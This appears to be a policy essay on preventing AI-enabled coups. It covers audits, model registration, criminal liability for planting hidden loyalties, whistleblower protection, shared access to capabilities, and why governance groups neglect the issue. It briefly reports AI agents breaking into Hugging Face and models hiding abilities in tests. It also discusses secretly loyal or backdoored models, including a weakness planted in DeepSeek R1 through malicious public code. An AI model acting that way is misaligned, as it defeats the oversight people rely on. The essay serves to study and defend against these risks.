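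Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Near-term audits would therefore not reliably catch a chief executive who lied to the auditors, but they would force him to deceive more people and falsify more records. The plan by Brundage and colleagues would let executives as well as directors see full reports, but findings about an executive should go only to the board.

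Government could also require developers to register their models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers confidentially tell a national registry how large each frontier model is, what data they trained it on, and what they know about its abilities and risks. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly stop a model's use by suspending its registration. Developers would have to register a model only when they wanted to deploy it, and Hadfield leaves open how far the requirement should apply to internal use. If it covered internal models, a chief executive who had hidden a loyalty in one would have to lie to the government about the model before selling it to anyone, though registration would not itself reveal the loyalty. The FRONTIER Act would register developers rather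 than models, and would require privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company.

### A crime that does not depend on permission

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offense. A company would be guilty if an AI system it developed and deployed, including for internal use, caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Darryl Slabe, a lawyer who researches liability for AI, developed the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and no existing offense clearly applied, because AI has no guilty mind. He modeled it on a British law against failing to prevent fraud.

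Directors would then have a reason to restrict the chief executive, because their company could be convicted if they did not. But the offense would apply only after serious harm, and it would punish the company and its shareholders rather than the chief executive directly. American law already has a basis for punishing executives personally. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees, without requiring proof that the officers took part in the violations or knew of them. Those cases concerned food and drug safety and carried modest penalties, and Slabe notes that courts usually require proof of fault when penalties are severe.

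A narrower criminal law would fit the scenario better. Congress could make it illegal for anyone, whatever their position, to knowingly put an undisclosed loyalty into a frontier model or to order a person or AI system to do so. Prosecutors would no longer have to argue about whether the insider was authorized, or wait until 50 people had died. Researchers who build disloyal models to test detection methods would need an exemption, probably on condition that they register the experiment. The law would also have to cover a subtler method that the AI Futures Project describes, in which an executive adds a rule to the internal model specification that resolves conflicts in his favor, then publishes a summary that omits it.

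Someone who expects to control the government may not fear prosecution. He might have more to fear from the AI, because, as the AI Futures Project points out, he couldn't be sure it was loyal to him rather than using him. The law would probably do more to deter the people whose help he needs. A security engineer who might otherwise help with an irregular request could refuse if helping put her at risk of prison.

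### Giving the government the same control

Stronger oversight of executives, like government testing of models, gives officials more power over AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use, even inside the company, after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's chief executive would welcome this power if he had the secretary's trust, because the secretary could use it to shut down his rivals. A president who wanted a company to adjust its model to suit him could also threaten to have the model suspended, which would be a stronger threat than withholding contracts.

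The bill limits this power by having a provisional order expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the courts, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. These limits are useful, though 45 days is a long time if AI is improving quickly and one company is still running. Hadfield's registry would need similar limits, since whoever could suspend registrations could shut off every company's products.

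To limit leaks, the FRONTIER Act lets companies require auditors to work on the premises and limits incident reports to officials who need them. But if the only officials who see the reports work for the president, Congress and the public can't tell whether he is acting on them. Forethought wants developers to also share sensitive information with legislators from all the major parties. That would increase the risk of leaks but make it much harder for a president to hide a bargain with a company.

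### Employees as a check

Employees may notice tampering long before an auditor does. OpenBrain's security staff received an odd request from their chief executive, and any of them could have exposed the plot by questioning it. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly pass reports to officers and directors, excluding any whom a report accuses. That exclusion is one of the few provisions in any frontier-AI law that addresses possible wrongdoing by a company's leaders.

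The protection is narrow. Legislators removed contractors from it, and an engineer who works on training rather than safety may not qualify. An older state law protects most employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. But it may not help someone who reports a hidden loyalty in a model if planting one isn't clearly a crime, which is another reason to make it one. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed in September 2025, is suing under California law. According to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, he lost his job days before he was due to present safety findings to company leaders.

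Federal law has no whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have added one, but Trahan's summary of the Act lists no such section. Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Employees have also complained that their contracts discouraged them from speaking. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

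In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

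The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In the letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

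The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A developer needs rules on confidential information, because a careless disclosure could help a thief or a foreign government. It also needs staff who will talk frankly to outside investigators. Nobody has suggested that the dispute involved a hidden loyalty, but an employee who found one would face the same difficulty, because almost any evidence of it would be sensitive. SB 53 might not protect someone who took that evidence to METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Congress could use the FRONTIER Act to close this gap by protecting employees who speak to the auditors and assessors the bill would require.

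Employees will become a weaker check as AI takes over their work. Forethought wants companies to preserve employees' influence over development even after AI could replace them. At a minimum, the people who control access to the weights and the monitors should remain human, and a written rule should require them to report any attempt to bypass the approval process, including one by the chief executive. OpenBrain's security staff had only a vague reason to be suspicious, but under such a rule the request would have been a clear violation that they had to report to the board.

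## Preventing exclusive access to the most capable systems

Even if a developer follows all these rules, a few people could end up with far better AI than anyone who oversees them. An honest, law-abiding model could still help a president find lawful ways to cut a hostile agency's funding, or work out which legislators might switch sides. It could prepare the president's defense to each lawsuit before anyone filed it, while opponents with weaker AI kept reacting too late.

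Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought argues that this delay will matter more as progress speeds up. If outsiders are six months behind and automated research makes progress five times as fast, the gap equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Giving everyone the same model would not fully close the gap, because an executive with enough computing power to run a million copies would still have a large advantage over a congressional committee that can run 100.

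### How widely to share

Releasing every capability to the public would prevent exclusive access, but it would also give dangerous ones to terrorists and hostile governments. For dangerous capabilities, Forethought recommends sharing access among several trusted bodies, which keeps both risks fairly low. It strongly opposes giving access to a single actor. Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the guardrails, because the first person to do so would have exclusive access.

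A calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose each body with access has a 2 percent chance per year of trying to seize power with it, and each of the others has a 70 percent chance of stopping the attempt. Each body also has a 0.2 percent chance of letting the capability leak to outsiders. Assume all these events are independent.

| Bodies with access | Successful seizure of power | Leak to outsiders | Sum |
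|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If a leak would be as bad as a coup, the best number of bodies with access is about four. If a leak would do little harm, many more should have access. If it would be ten times as bad as a coup, the same calculation gives one. Other bodies could then monitor how the holder uses the capability without being able to use it themselves. Forethought wants trusted outsiders to see logs of any powerful capability they can't use.

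Like the approvers of military orders, these bodies need to be independent. Three agencies that answer to the same president give thieves three targets, but are little better than one at preventing a coup by that president.

### Military, cyber, research and strategy capabilities

Military capabilities, such as designing new weapons, need the tightest limits. Forethought would bar private companies from researching weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises the work, and it wants both the legislature and the executive to oversee any government program. Overseers should consider what a factory could make, whatever its stated purpose, because an automated plant that builds delivery drones might be able to switch quickly to armed ones.

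Hacking skills are also dangerous, but defenders need them quickly. Forethought would give them first to the people who protect AI developers, armed forces and oversight bodies, then to others once the most important systems are secure. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave it to selected partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, for defensive work. This gave the partners a head start on attackers, but it left the choice of partners to a private company. Someone also has to monitor the defenders, because a defender who finds a flaw in a military network could keep it secret and exploit it later.

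Companies have the strongest commercial reasons not to share AI that can do AI research, because it could keep them ahead of rivals. Forethought wants several teams of employees, outside auditors and government testing institutes to have access to such AI, and no small group of executives to have a much better model or much more computing power. Otherwise, executives could hide a loyalty in an AI system using methods that the auditors' weaker AI would not recognize. However, every additional copy could leak to a competitor or a foreign government.

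Strategic advice is the easiest capability to share. Forethought would make it public wherever possible. It doubts that doing so would be catastrophic, but it is unsure how far AI will surpass people at strategy and persuasion. If public access would be too disruptive, Forethought would give trusted outsiders, including every political party and friendly foreign governments, the same access as the head of state. Sharing would also help propagandists, but their opponents would have the same tools.

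These categories are harder to separate in practice because one general-purpose model may have all four capabilities. Its developer would have to set different guardrails for different users, and whoever controlled those guardrails would decide who could use each capability.

### Early access for the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. One of them is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government select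 together.

The program is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline suggested a 90-day period. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* still calls the developers "voluntold", and a company that depends on federal contracts may find it hard to refuse.

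There are good security reasons for early access. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operators should have time to fix them before criminals get a similar model. The order also tells officials to help local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early testing could also limit a chief executive's exclusive access to a model that his company may have been using for months.

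The concern is that the order gives privileged access only to executive branch agencies, with none for Congress or the courts. The test measures hacking ability, but the model these agencies get may also be very good at political strategy or surveillance. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on use but does not limit the agencies to defense. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, so the government's lead over the public could be much longer. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes the criteria for choosing partners as still undefined, so a president might be able to favor friendly companies.

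A 30-day lead is probably too short to make a coup much easier today, but it would matter more if AI were improving several times as fast. Congress could keep the security benefits and reduce the risk by giving the Government Accountability Office access at the same time, restricting agencies to defensive uses, and requiring the NSA to name the covered models after their release.

The government's influence may already go further than the order. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA scrutinizes and occasionally slows unreleased models more than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials have handled the issue. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, also leads a new federal AI task force,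 according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Secret vetting could stop a dangerous release, but outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or to keep it for themselves.

### The cryptography findings

Encryption became a test of this arrangement in late 2026. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

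On 3 December the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also describes a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

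The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December does not mention a request to pause. The companies said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

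Secrecy gives defenders time. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Ma (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the findings probably affect the older cryptographic systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. Those older systems protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, but many organizations will presumably take longer.

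A small team that alone knew how to break common encryption would have an extreme form of exclusive access. It could read the messages of legislators, judges and journalists. It might also be able to forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update or an order is genuine. If a robot army relied on the affected methods, separate keys would no longer stop one commander from directing another's machines. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and an attack may require enormous computing power. If so, only the few companies and governments with the most computing power could carry one out.

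The restriction would be easier to justify if it were temporary. Once most organizations have switched to the newer methods, the secret will be much less useful, although anyone who recorded old messages might still be able to decrypt them. The companies and the government could agree to publish the findings when the switch reaches a certain point. In the meantime, they could brief senior members of both parties on the congressional intelligence committees. Only a few more people would know the secret, and some of them would not answer to the president.

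### Designing a single government-led project

A government worried about theft could merge the leading developers into one project. By 2025, a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Forethought accepts that centralization could reduce racing, fund more safety work and make model weights harder to steal. But a single project would have no competitors, and so no commercial reason to share its best models, and outsiders might not understand its methods well enough to audit them. The army would also depend on one supplier. Forethought therefore opposes a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and prefers a public-private partnership to nationalization.

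If a merger happens anyway, the plan Forethought wants written would include a board chosen by several groups. On a nine-member board, for example, the president might choose three members, each party's leaders in Congress two, and allied governments and scientific academies one each. If major decisions needed six votes, the five members chosen by the president and his party's leaders could not make them alone.

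American law makes such a board difficult to create. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't itself appoint officials who exercise significant executive power. Congress's representatives on the board might have to be non-voting observers, or the president might have to appoint members from lists that each party supplied. Giving an ally a say has a precedent in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent.

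To audit a classified project, auditors would need security clearances, access to its facilities and a right to report to both parties in Congress without the project's leaders editing the report. They would also need AI tools from outside the project, since a disloyal model could sabotage an audit of itself. They could use a model that another developer trained before the merger, but that model would fall further behind the project's own every month. Keeping a second developer near the frontier would work better, though it would sacrifice some of the security that justified the merger.

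With an expiry date, lawmakers would have to decide again whether to continue the project. But Congress may fail to renew a security program on time, as the lapse of Section 702 showed, and a foreign rival would keep working during the delay. The model weights and data centers would also still exist after the project's legal authority ended. It may be better for only the project's monopoly to expire. Unless lawmakers renewed it, other companies would regain the right to build competing models and could sell access to the project's existing ones.

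The plan should also guarantee Congress, the courts and the opposition party access to current models, with enough computing power to use them. If the project could run a million copies of a model, reserving 5 percent of its capacity would let these groups run 50,000 between them. Separate guarantees for companies could keep any one company from controlling everything the project relied on.

Agreeing on all this would be much harder in the week after a major cyberattack, when a plan written only for speed and secrecy would easily be adopted if it were the only one ready. Both parties also have more reason to accept limits while neither knows who will be president when the project starts. Having a plan ready could make a merger more tempting, so the plan should specify when a merger would not be justified.

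### Disclosing capabilities and computing use

Congress can't demand access to a model it doesn't know exists. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. Developers could publish a redacted version of this information and give a fuller one to trusted outsiders.

Auditors could use the same computing records to detect secret training runs and heavy use of a model that hid its abilities in tests. If a developer had a million chips and its declared projects accounted for 920,000, auditors could ask how the other 80,000 were being used. They would also need to inspect a sample of the declared projects, because a plotter could label a secret project as routine research.

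However, disclosure can speed up a race. A company that learns its rival has automated AI research may skip safety tests to catch up, and a foreign government may decide to steal the model. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the cryptographic weaknesses existed and what defenders should do, but kept their methods secret. This partial disclosure still alerted adversaries that there were weaknesses to find.

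### Data centers in several democracies

Foreign checks could survive a successful coup even though domestic ones might not, so Forethought suggests supporting frontier AI development and the chip supply chain in several countries. If an American developer kept 40 percent of its chips in Canada, Norway and Japan, those governments could shut the chips off after a coup in Washington. The plotters would still have the other 60 percent, and they could move their most important work to the United States beforehand. The host countries would have more leverage if each also had a copy of the latest model and a legal right to run it, since they could then defend their own networks if Washington cut them off.

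Every additional site gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, and a host that is democratic today may not remain so. Spreading the ability to build frontier models could also speed up the AI race. More developers would fear falling behind, and some would cut back on safety testing.

That objection applies mainly to creating new frontier developers. An ally that can run an American model in its own data center has less reason to train a competitor, although it might learn enough from the model to build one later. Guaranteeing allies access is therefore probably the better first step. Independent developers abroad would cost more and add to the race, but allies could still rely on them if an American government or company broke its promise of access.

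## Why established governance organizations have left the subject aside

Established AI governance organizations have worked on several of the safeguards against coups, but mostly for other reasons, such as catching foreign spies or making companies more careful. Few have a program on the danger that a president or a company's own leaders will use AI to seize power. In April 2025 the interviewer Rob Wiblin told Davidson on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought most AI policy organizations had no such program. No organization appears to have explained publicly why it stayed out, so the reasons mostly have to be inferred. The most likely reason is that nobody able to use such work is asking for it, and fear of seeming partisan probably matters too.

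### What these organizations work on

The field has known about this danger since at least 2018. That year, Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, warned of "robust totalitarianism" in a research agenda for AI governance, and OpenAI published a charter that commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Neither document led to much work on preventing coups.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists better risk management at frontier developers first among the institute's main lines of work. This includes frameworks for outsiders to review whether companies keep their commitments. Such reviews might expose an executive who had evaded the company's rules, but they are mainly useful for catching careless companies.

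On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists "power concentration or threats to democracy" among the extreme risks of AI. But it classes them as societal harms, separate from severe misuse, for which its examples are bioweapons and disinformation. This classification makes it easy to miss that a president who orders an army's robots to surround the legislature is also misusing AI.

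RAND, a large American research institute, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University study AI mainly as a matter of national security. RAND's best-known work on frontier developers concerns the theft of model weights. A 2025 RAND paper on the hard security problems of very advanced AI treats shifts in power mostly as shifts between countries. CSET has examined how commanders could trust AI advisers too much, which is close to Forethought's scenario of the hacked military adviser, except that no one is plotting to seize power.

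| Organization | Relevant work | Since | Main threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Risk management at developers | First on its list for 2025 | Unsafe company practices |
| RAND | Security of model weights | 2024 | Thieves, including foreign states |
| CSET | AI in military decisions | 2025 | Misplaced trust in AI advice |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Lists power concentration as a risk | By March 2026 | Not specified |
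| Institute for Law & AI | Law-following AI | 2022, when O'Keefe began writing about it | Anyone who gives an illegal order, including a president |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | AI integrity | 2026 | Foreign states and insiders |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Secret loyalties in government AI | By 2026 | Several, including the people who run the government |

Of these seven, only the Institute for Law & AI is on 80,000 Hours' list of organizations interested in AI-enabled power concentration. The others work on parts of the problem, but most would probably not describe their work as preventing a coup.

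### A field built around other dangers

AI governance developed in response to fears that AI would escape human control and that criminals, terrorists or hostile states would misuse it. For both problems, the developer and its government are the ones to advise, and success means an AI system that does what its operator wants. Coups remain a danger even when AI does what its operator wants. Wiblin and Davidson began their discussion by assuming that researchers had largely solved the problem of making AI obey, the point at which many of the field's own scenarios end.

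Older concerns about accidents and misuse also led people to favor remedies that could make a coup easier. They tended to want fewer developers and tighter limits on access, and some wanted a single centralized project so that companies would not race. Advocates of openly available models objected that this would concentrate power. Wiblin admitted that he and others worried about AI risk had not given them much sympathy. Davidson agreed, and said the safety community had overestimated the importance of restricting capabilities, although he wanted two or three leading developers rather than ten. An organization that has argued for tighter access for years would find it awkward to start working on coup prevention, because it would then have to ask who will keep the access.

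Technical research has a similar gap. Davidson told AXRP that many people have studied accidental misalignment, but very few have studied how to detect deliberately hidden loyalties. He also said that security work concentrates on stopping outsiders from copying a model's weights, while a plotter inside the company needs to edit them. This is an insider's description of the field, not any organization's account of itself, but the published work largely supports it.

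The subject's newness may also explain some of the neglect, though not why some parts of it have received more attention than others. When Davidson spoke to Wiblin, Lukas Finnveden had worked on the subject longer than any other researcher, and he had done so full time for less than a year. Institutes plan their research in advance, so they were unlikely to have programs ready in early 2025. By 2026, organizations had taken up hidden loyalties, but few were working on what a president might do with AI.

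### Access to companies and officials

Governance organizations need information that only companies and governments have. A researcher studying how a developer tests its models depends on the people who run the tests, and a think tank that wants to change a rule needs officials to listen to it. If an organization publishes a report on how a chief executive or president could seize power, those people may stop talking to it.

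Established governance organizations may have avoided the subject because they rely on the companies and governments that it implicates, though this is an outsider's inference from circumstantial evidence. GovAI's work on company practices benefits from the companies' cooperation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works with the British government, and RAND runs research centers for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The people who understand training best often work for the developers themselves. When Wiblin asked where someone could make a career of preventing power grabs, Davidson recommended the frontier developers. Staff there can do useful work on safeguards, but they can't easily publish a paper about the danger posed by the head of their own company.

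Dependence on access to AI companies may make organizations more careful about how they discuss company leaders without keeping them off the subject altogether. The best example is Apollo Research, which needs access more than most think tanks do because it tests models for companies including OpenAI, sometimes before release. In April 2025 it still published a report warning that a company using powerful AI behind closed doors could gain enough unchecked power to threaten democracy. The AI Futures Project went further and made a chief executive the villain of its scenario, but its leader had already left OpenAI, so he had less access to lose.

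Officials can punish an organization that resists their plans for AI, not just refuse to meet with it, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 showed. That dispute came too late to explain why think tanks had ignored coups until then, and its effect since is uncertain. Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot" and treat it as a reason to study concentrated power, but a group that relies on federal contracts might decide to keep quiet.

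### Fear of taking sides

A warning about a president's power can sound like an attack on the current president, and this is the only cause that people in the field have said affected their own behavior. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had first written her profile for the organization about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject to extreme power concentration partly because "coups" was a more "spicy" framing and more likely to draw readers into political argument, and partly because she had come to care more about other routes to concentrated power. 80,000 Hours also has a version of the material titled *AI-enabled power grabs*, but its main profile now advises against that phrase as well.

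Most people in both parties would lose if one person took control, so both parties have reason to support limits. Hadshar worried that the limits would lose that shared support if one party came to see them as the other's project. Davidson likewise advised against drawing public attention to the danger in ways that point at particular people. He recommended arguing for transparency and secure AI on the many other grounds available.

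American charity law reinforces this caution. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which forbids them to support or oppose candidates for office. They may lobby for legislation within limits. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission can choose a formula that lets it spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. Research and public education don't count toward the limit if they don't urge a vote on a bill. A think tank could therefore publish a detailed study of how any president might misuse military AI and lobby for a law to prevent it, but it could not tell voters that a particular candidate would stage a coup.

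Longview Philanthropy's exclusion of partisan proposals and election work is similarly narrow. Longview also asks applicants to plan for others misinterpreting or politicizing their work. An applicant could still propose limits on every future president, but could not write about the current one as though he were the problem.

Neither the law nor Longview's rule forbids the subject, so they can't fully explain why organizations avoid it. Fear of retaliation may explain more. President Trump announced in May 2025 that the government would take away Harvard's tax exemption, and a small think tank would find it much harder than Harvard to pay for a long legal fight. No AI governance organization is known to have given this as its reason, but one that avoided the subject out of fear would be unlikely to say so.

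### Each specialist sees a part

Longview writes that the problem "sprawls across disciplines". Suppose a general plans to seize the capital with armed drones that run on a company's AI model. The company recently bought its main rival, and its chief executive, an ally of the general, has hidden a loyalty in the model. An antitrust lawyer might ask whether the merger will raise prices. A military lawyer would check whether the drones can tell soldiers from civilians, and a security engineer would check whether a foreign government had stolen the weights. An alignment researcher might test whether the model had developed strange goals by accident. All four could do their jobs well without finding any sign of the plot.

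A scholar of coups would know what the general needs to do, but has little professional reason to study this country. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Much of the advice is also meant for rulers. As the EuroSafeAI researcher points out, the literature on "coup-proofing" examines how rulers protect themselves from their own armies. Preventing an AI-enabled coup would often mean using the same methods to protect institutions from the ruler.

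Hadshar doubts that existing specialists will fill these gaps unprompted. She values work on antitrust and inequality, but doesn't think it will naturally lead to checks designed for a world where AI workers can be loyal to one person. People who study government use of AI mostly ask how to manage a particular deployment, or discuss the subject broadly without considering the most extreme outcomes. This is her judgment as an observer, and antitrust groups have not said that they considered working on AI-enabled coups and decided against it. They may never have heard of the subject.

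Lawyers and AI researchers have sometimes worked across these boundaries. O'Keefe and his colleagues, for example, combined constitutional law, agency law and the design of AI agents. They could do this partly because legal scholars can choose their own subjects and publish in law reviews without an agency commissioning the work.

### No client and few jobs

Think tanks usually need someone to act on their findings. Researchers who study whether AI helps terrorists build a bioweapon can take their results to government institutes in Britain or the United States that already test models for that danger. There is no such office for research on how a president could misuse military AI. The agencies with the most relevant powers answer to the president. Congress is the natural client, but few of its staff specialize in AI, and the president's party often controls at least one house. RAND's sponsors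 in the Pentagon could commission a study of how to limit the Pentagon's own leaders, but they have little incentive to.

There is no obvious regulator either. The new frontier-AI laws define catastrophe mainly by deaths and property damage, so a company need not hire anyone to assess whether its chief executive could take over the country. Banks, by contrast, have compliance staff because regulators require certain checks. Wiblin also pointed to a cultural difference, since banks and armies expect to need controls on their own senior people, while technology companies usually do not.

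Without clients or required checks, there are few jobs, as 80,000 Hours says. Davidson told AXRP that people who want to do this research have no good route into it. The EuroSafeAI researcher finds that most people he meets agree concentrated power is a large concern but are often unsure what to do about it. A director with money for one new post would find it easier to hire someone for a subject with established methods and an existing audience.

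80,000 Hours, whose purpose is to advise people on which problems to work on, ranks this one among the most pressing in the world. But it advises most people only to keep the problem in mind, which may prolong the shortage of people working on it. It tells people who are well placed to help that the problem is "pretty likely to be your best option", but cautious readers could easily assume they aren't in that group.

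80,000 Hours published its advice in September 2025, after the field had overlooked the subject for years, so the advice can't have caused the original neglect. It is better understood as part of a loop in which few people enter because there are few defined tasks, and few people are available to define them. Forethought passes volunteers' details to other researchers, but it can help only some of them and is too small to replace a profession's hiring market.

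### The same work under another name

In 2025 Davidson recommended describing work on hidden loyalties as "system integrity" in many settings, because talk of coups sounds extreme and seems to accuse someone. The term also gives companies a commercial reason to act, since armies will pay for a system they can trust even if they distrust its builders. Wiblin suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might fund the work, because no army could accept even a small chance that a foreign power had planted a way to switch off its weapons.

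Banerjee and Aarne's report for IAPS makes much the same case. It presents AI integrity as defending America against its adversaries, and asks the government to hire three program managers at DARPA and similar agencies to work on it. The report describes how a lone security researcher planted a weakness in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by leaving malicious text in public code repositories, and warns that a hostile state could do much worse. Banerjee's MATS profile, by contrast, describes his job in terms of concentrated power, and 80,000 Hours lists an earlier essay of his on secretly loyal AI under "power grabs". Banerjee has therefore worked on much the same problem under two names, and the report to policymakers uses the one that makes foreign adversaries the main threat.

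Other groups have used similar language. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that works on innovation policy, has published a brief on preventing AI "sleeper agents", a term from espionage. Longview's call for proposals has a section headed "AI integrity and secret loyalties", where the examples of possible culprits are a hostile state and a small group inside an AI company. That section does not mention a president, although the sections on government and autonomous weapons cover the dangers of official power.

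Much of the technical work is the same whoever the culprit is. A log that nobody can alter will record tampering by a Chinese spy or by the chief executive. But how the threat is framed affects who runs the tests, and an agency that answers to the president has little reason to look for AI systems that are loyal to him. Integrity work can therefore attract money and staff without covering tampering by its own sponsors.

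The term "power concentration" has a different drawback. It is broad enough to include taxation, unemployment and the quality of public debate, so people can join the field without working on coups. Hadshar said that if she had to pick one area, she would choose tools that help people understand events, because they would be useful against many dangers. That may well be the right choice, but it means growth in the field would not necessarily produce more people to write rules for military robots.

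### Which explanation fits the pattern

The explanations lead to different predictions about who would study three versions of the threat: tampering by a foreign state, a plot by a company's leaders, and a plot by a head of state.

| Explanation | Foreign state | Company leaders | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early focus on misaligned AI and outside misusers | Taken up | Left aside | Left aside |
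| Dependence on access | Taken up | Left aside | Left aside |
| Fear of seeming partisan | Taken up | Taken up | Left aside |
| Divided expertise | Left aside | Left aside | Left aside |
| No client | Taken up | Partly taken up | Left aside |
| What has happened | Taken up | Partly taken up | Mostly left aside |

The lack of a client best explains why organizations took up some parts of the field sooner than others. Security agencies want protection from foreign tampering. Regulators in California and Brussels have some interest in what happens inside companies, as do the companies' customers. Almost nobody with a budget asks for research on restraining a head of state. Divided expertise and the shortage of jobs help explain only why the field as a whole is small.

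This evidence is weak because it covers only a handful of organizations and the predictions are rough. Fear of seeming partisan explains it nearly as well as the lack of a client does. The two causes are also hard to separate, since work on foreign threats both has a client and avoids the partisan risk.

The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary is the clearest exception among the think tanks, because it openly discusses loyalty to the government's own leaders. It also seems to avoid both obstacles. Its proposed evaluator would give the work a client in Congress, and its example from the Biden White House makes the danger recognizable to Republicans as well as Democrats. The Institute for Law & AI achieved something similar by using a fictional president in 2032 whose party it doesn't name.

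Think tanks may have avoided research on loyalties to a sitting president because they had no client for it or because they feared the political cost. If a congressional committee or the Government Accountability Office offered to pay for the research, the think tanks that had lacked only a client would apply, and fear of the political cost would explain why others still stayed away.

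## Whether the work is premature or cannot succeed

Critics can argue that work on preventing AI-enabled coups is premature, that it can't succeed, or that it would make a coup more likely. Most of these objections appear in 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, which recommends the work anyway. Progress in AI during 2026 has weakened the claim that it is too early. The other two objections count against only some of the proposed tasks.

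### How far off the capabilities are

The case for waiting is that AI that could help someone seize a state is still far off, rules written now will not fit it, and power may stay widely distributed without special effort.

Supporters of the work accept that today's AI is not capable enough to enable the coups they worry about. Forethought's threat model assumes much more capable systems. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its level in late 2025, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power.

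Expert surveys are a poor guide to when such systems will arrive. In one survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. When asked a similar question about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, 69 years later.

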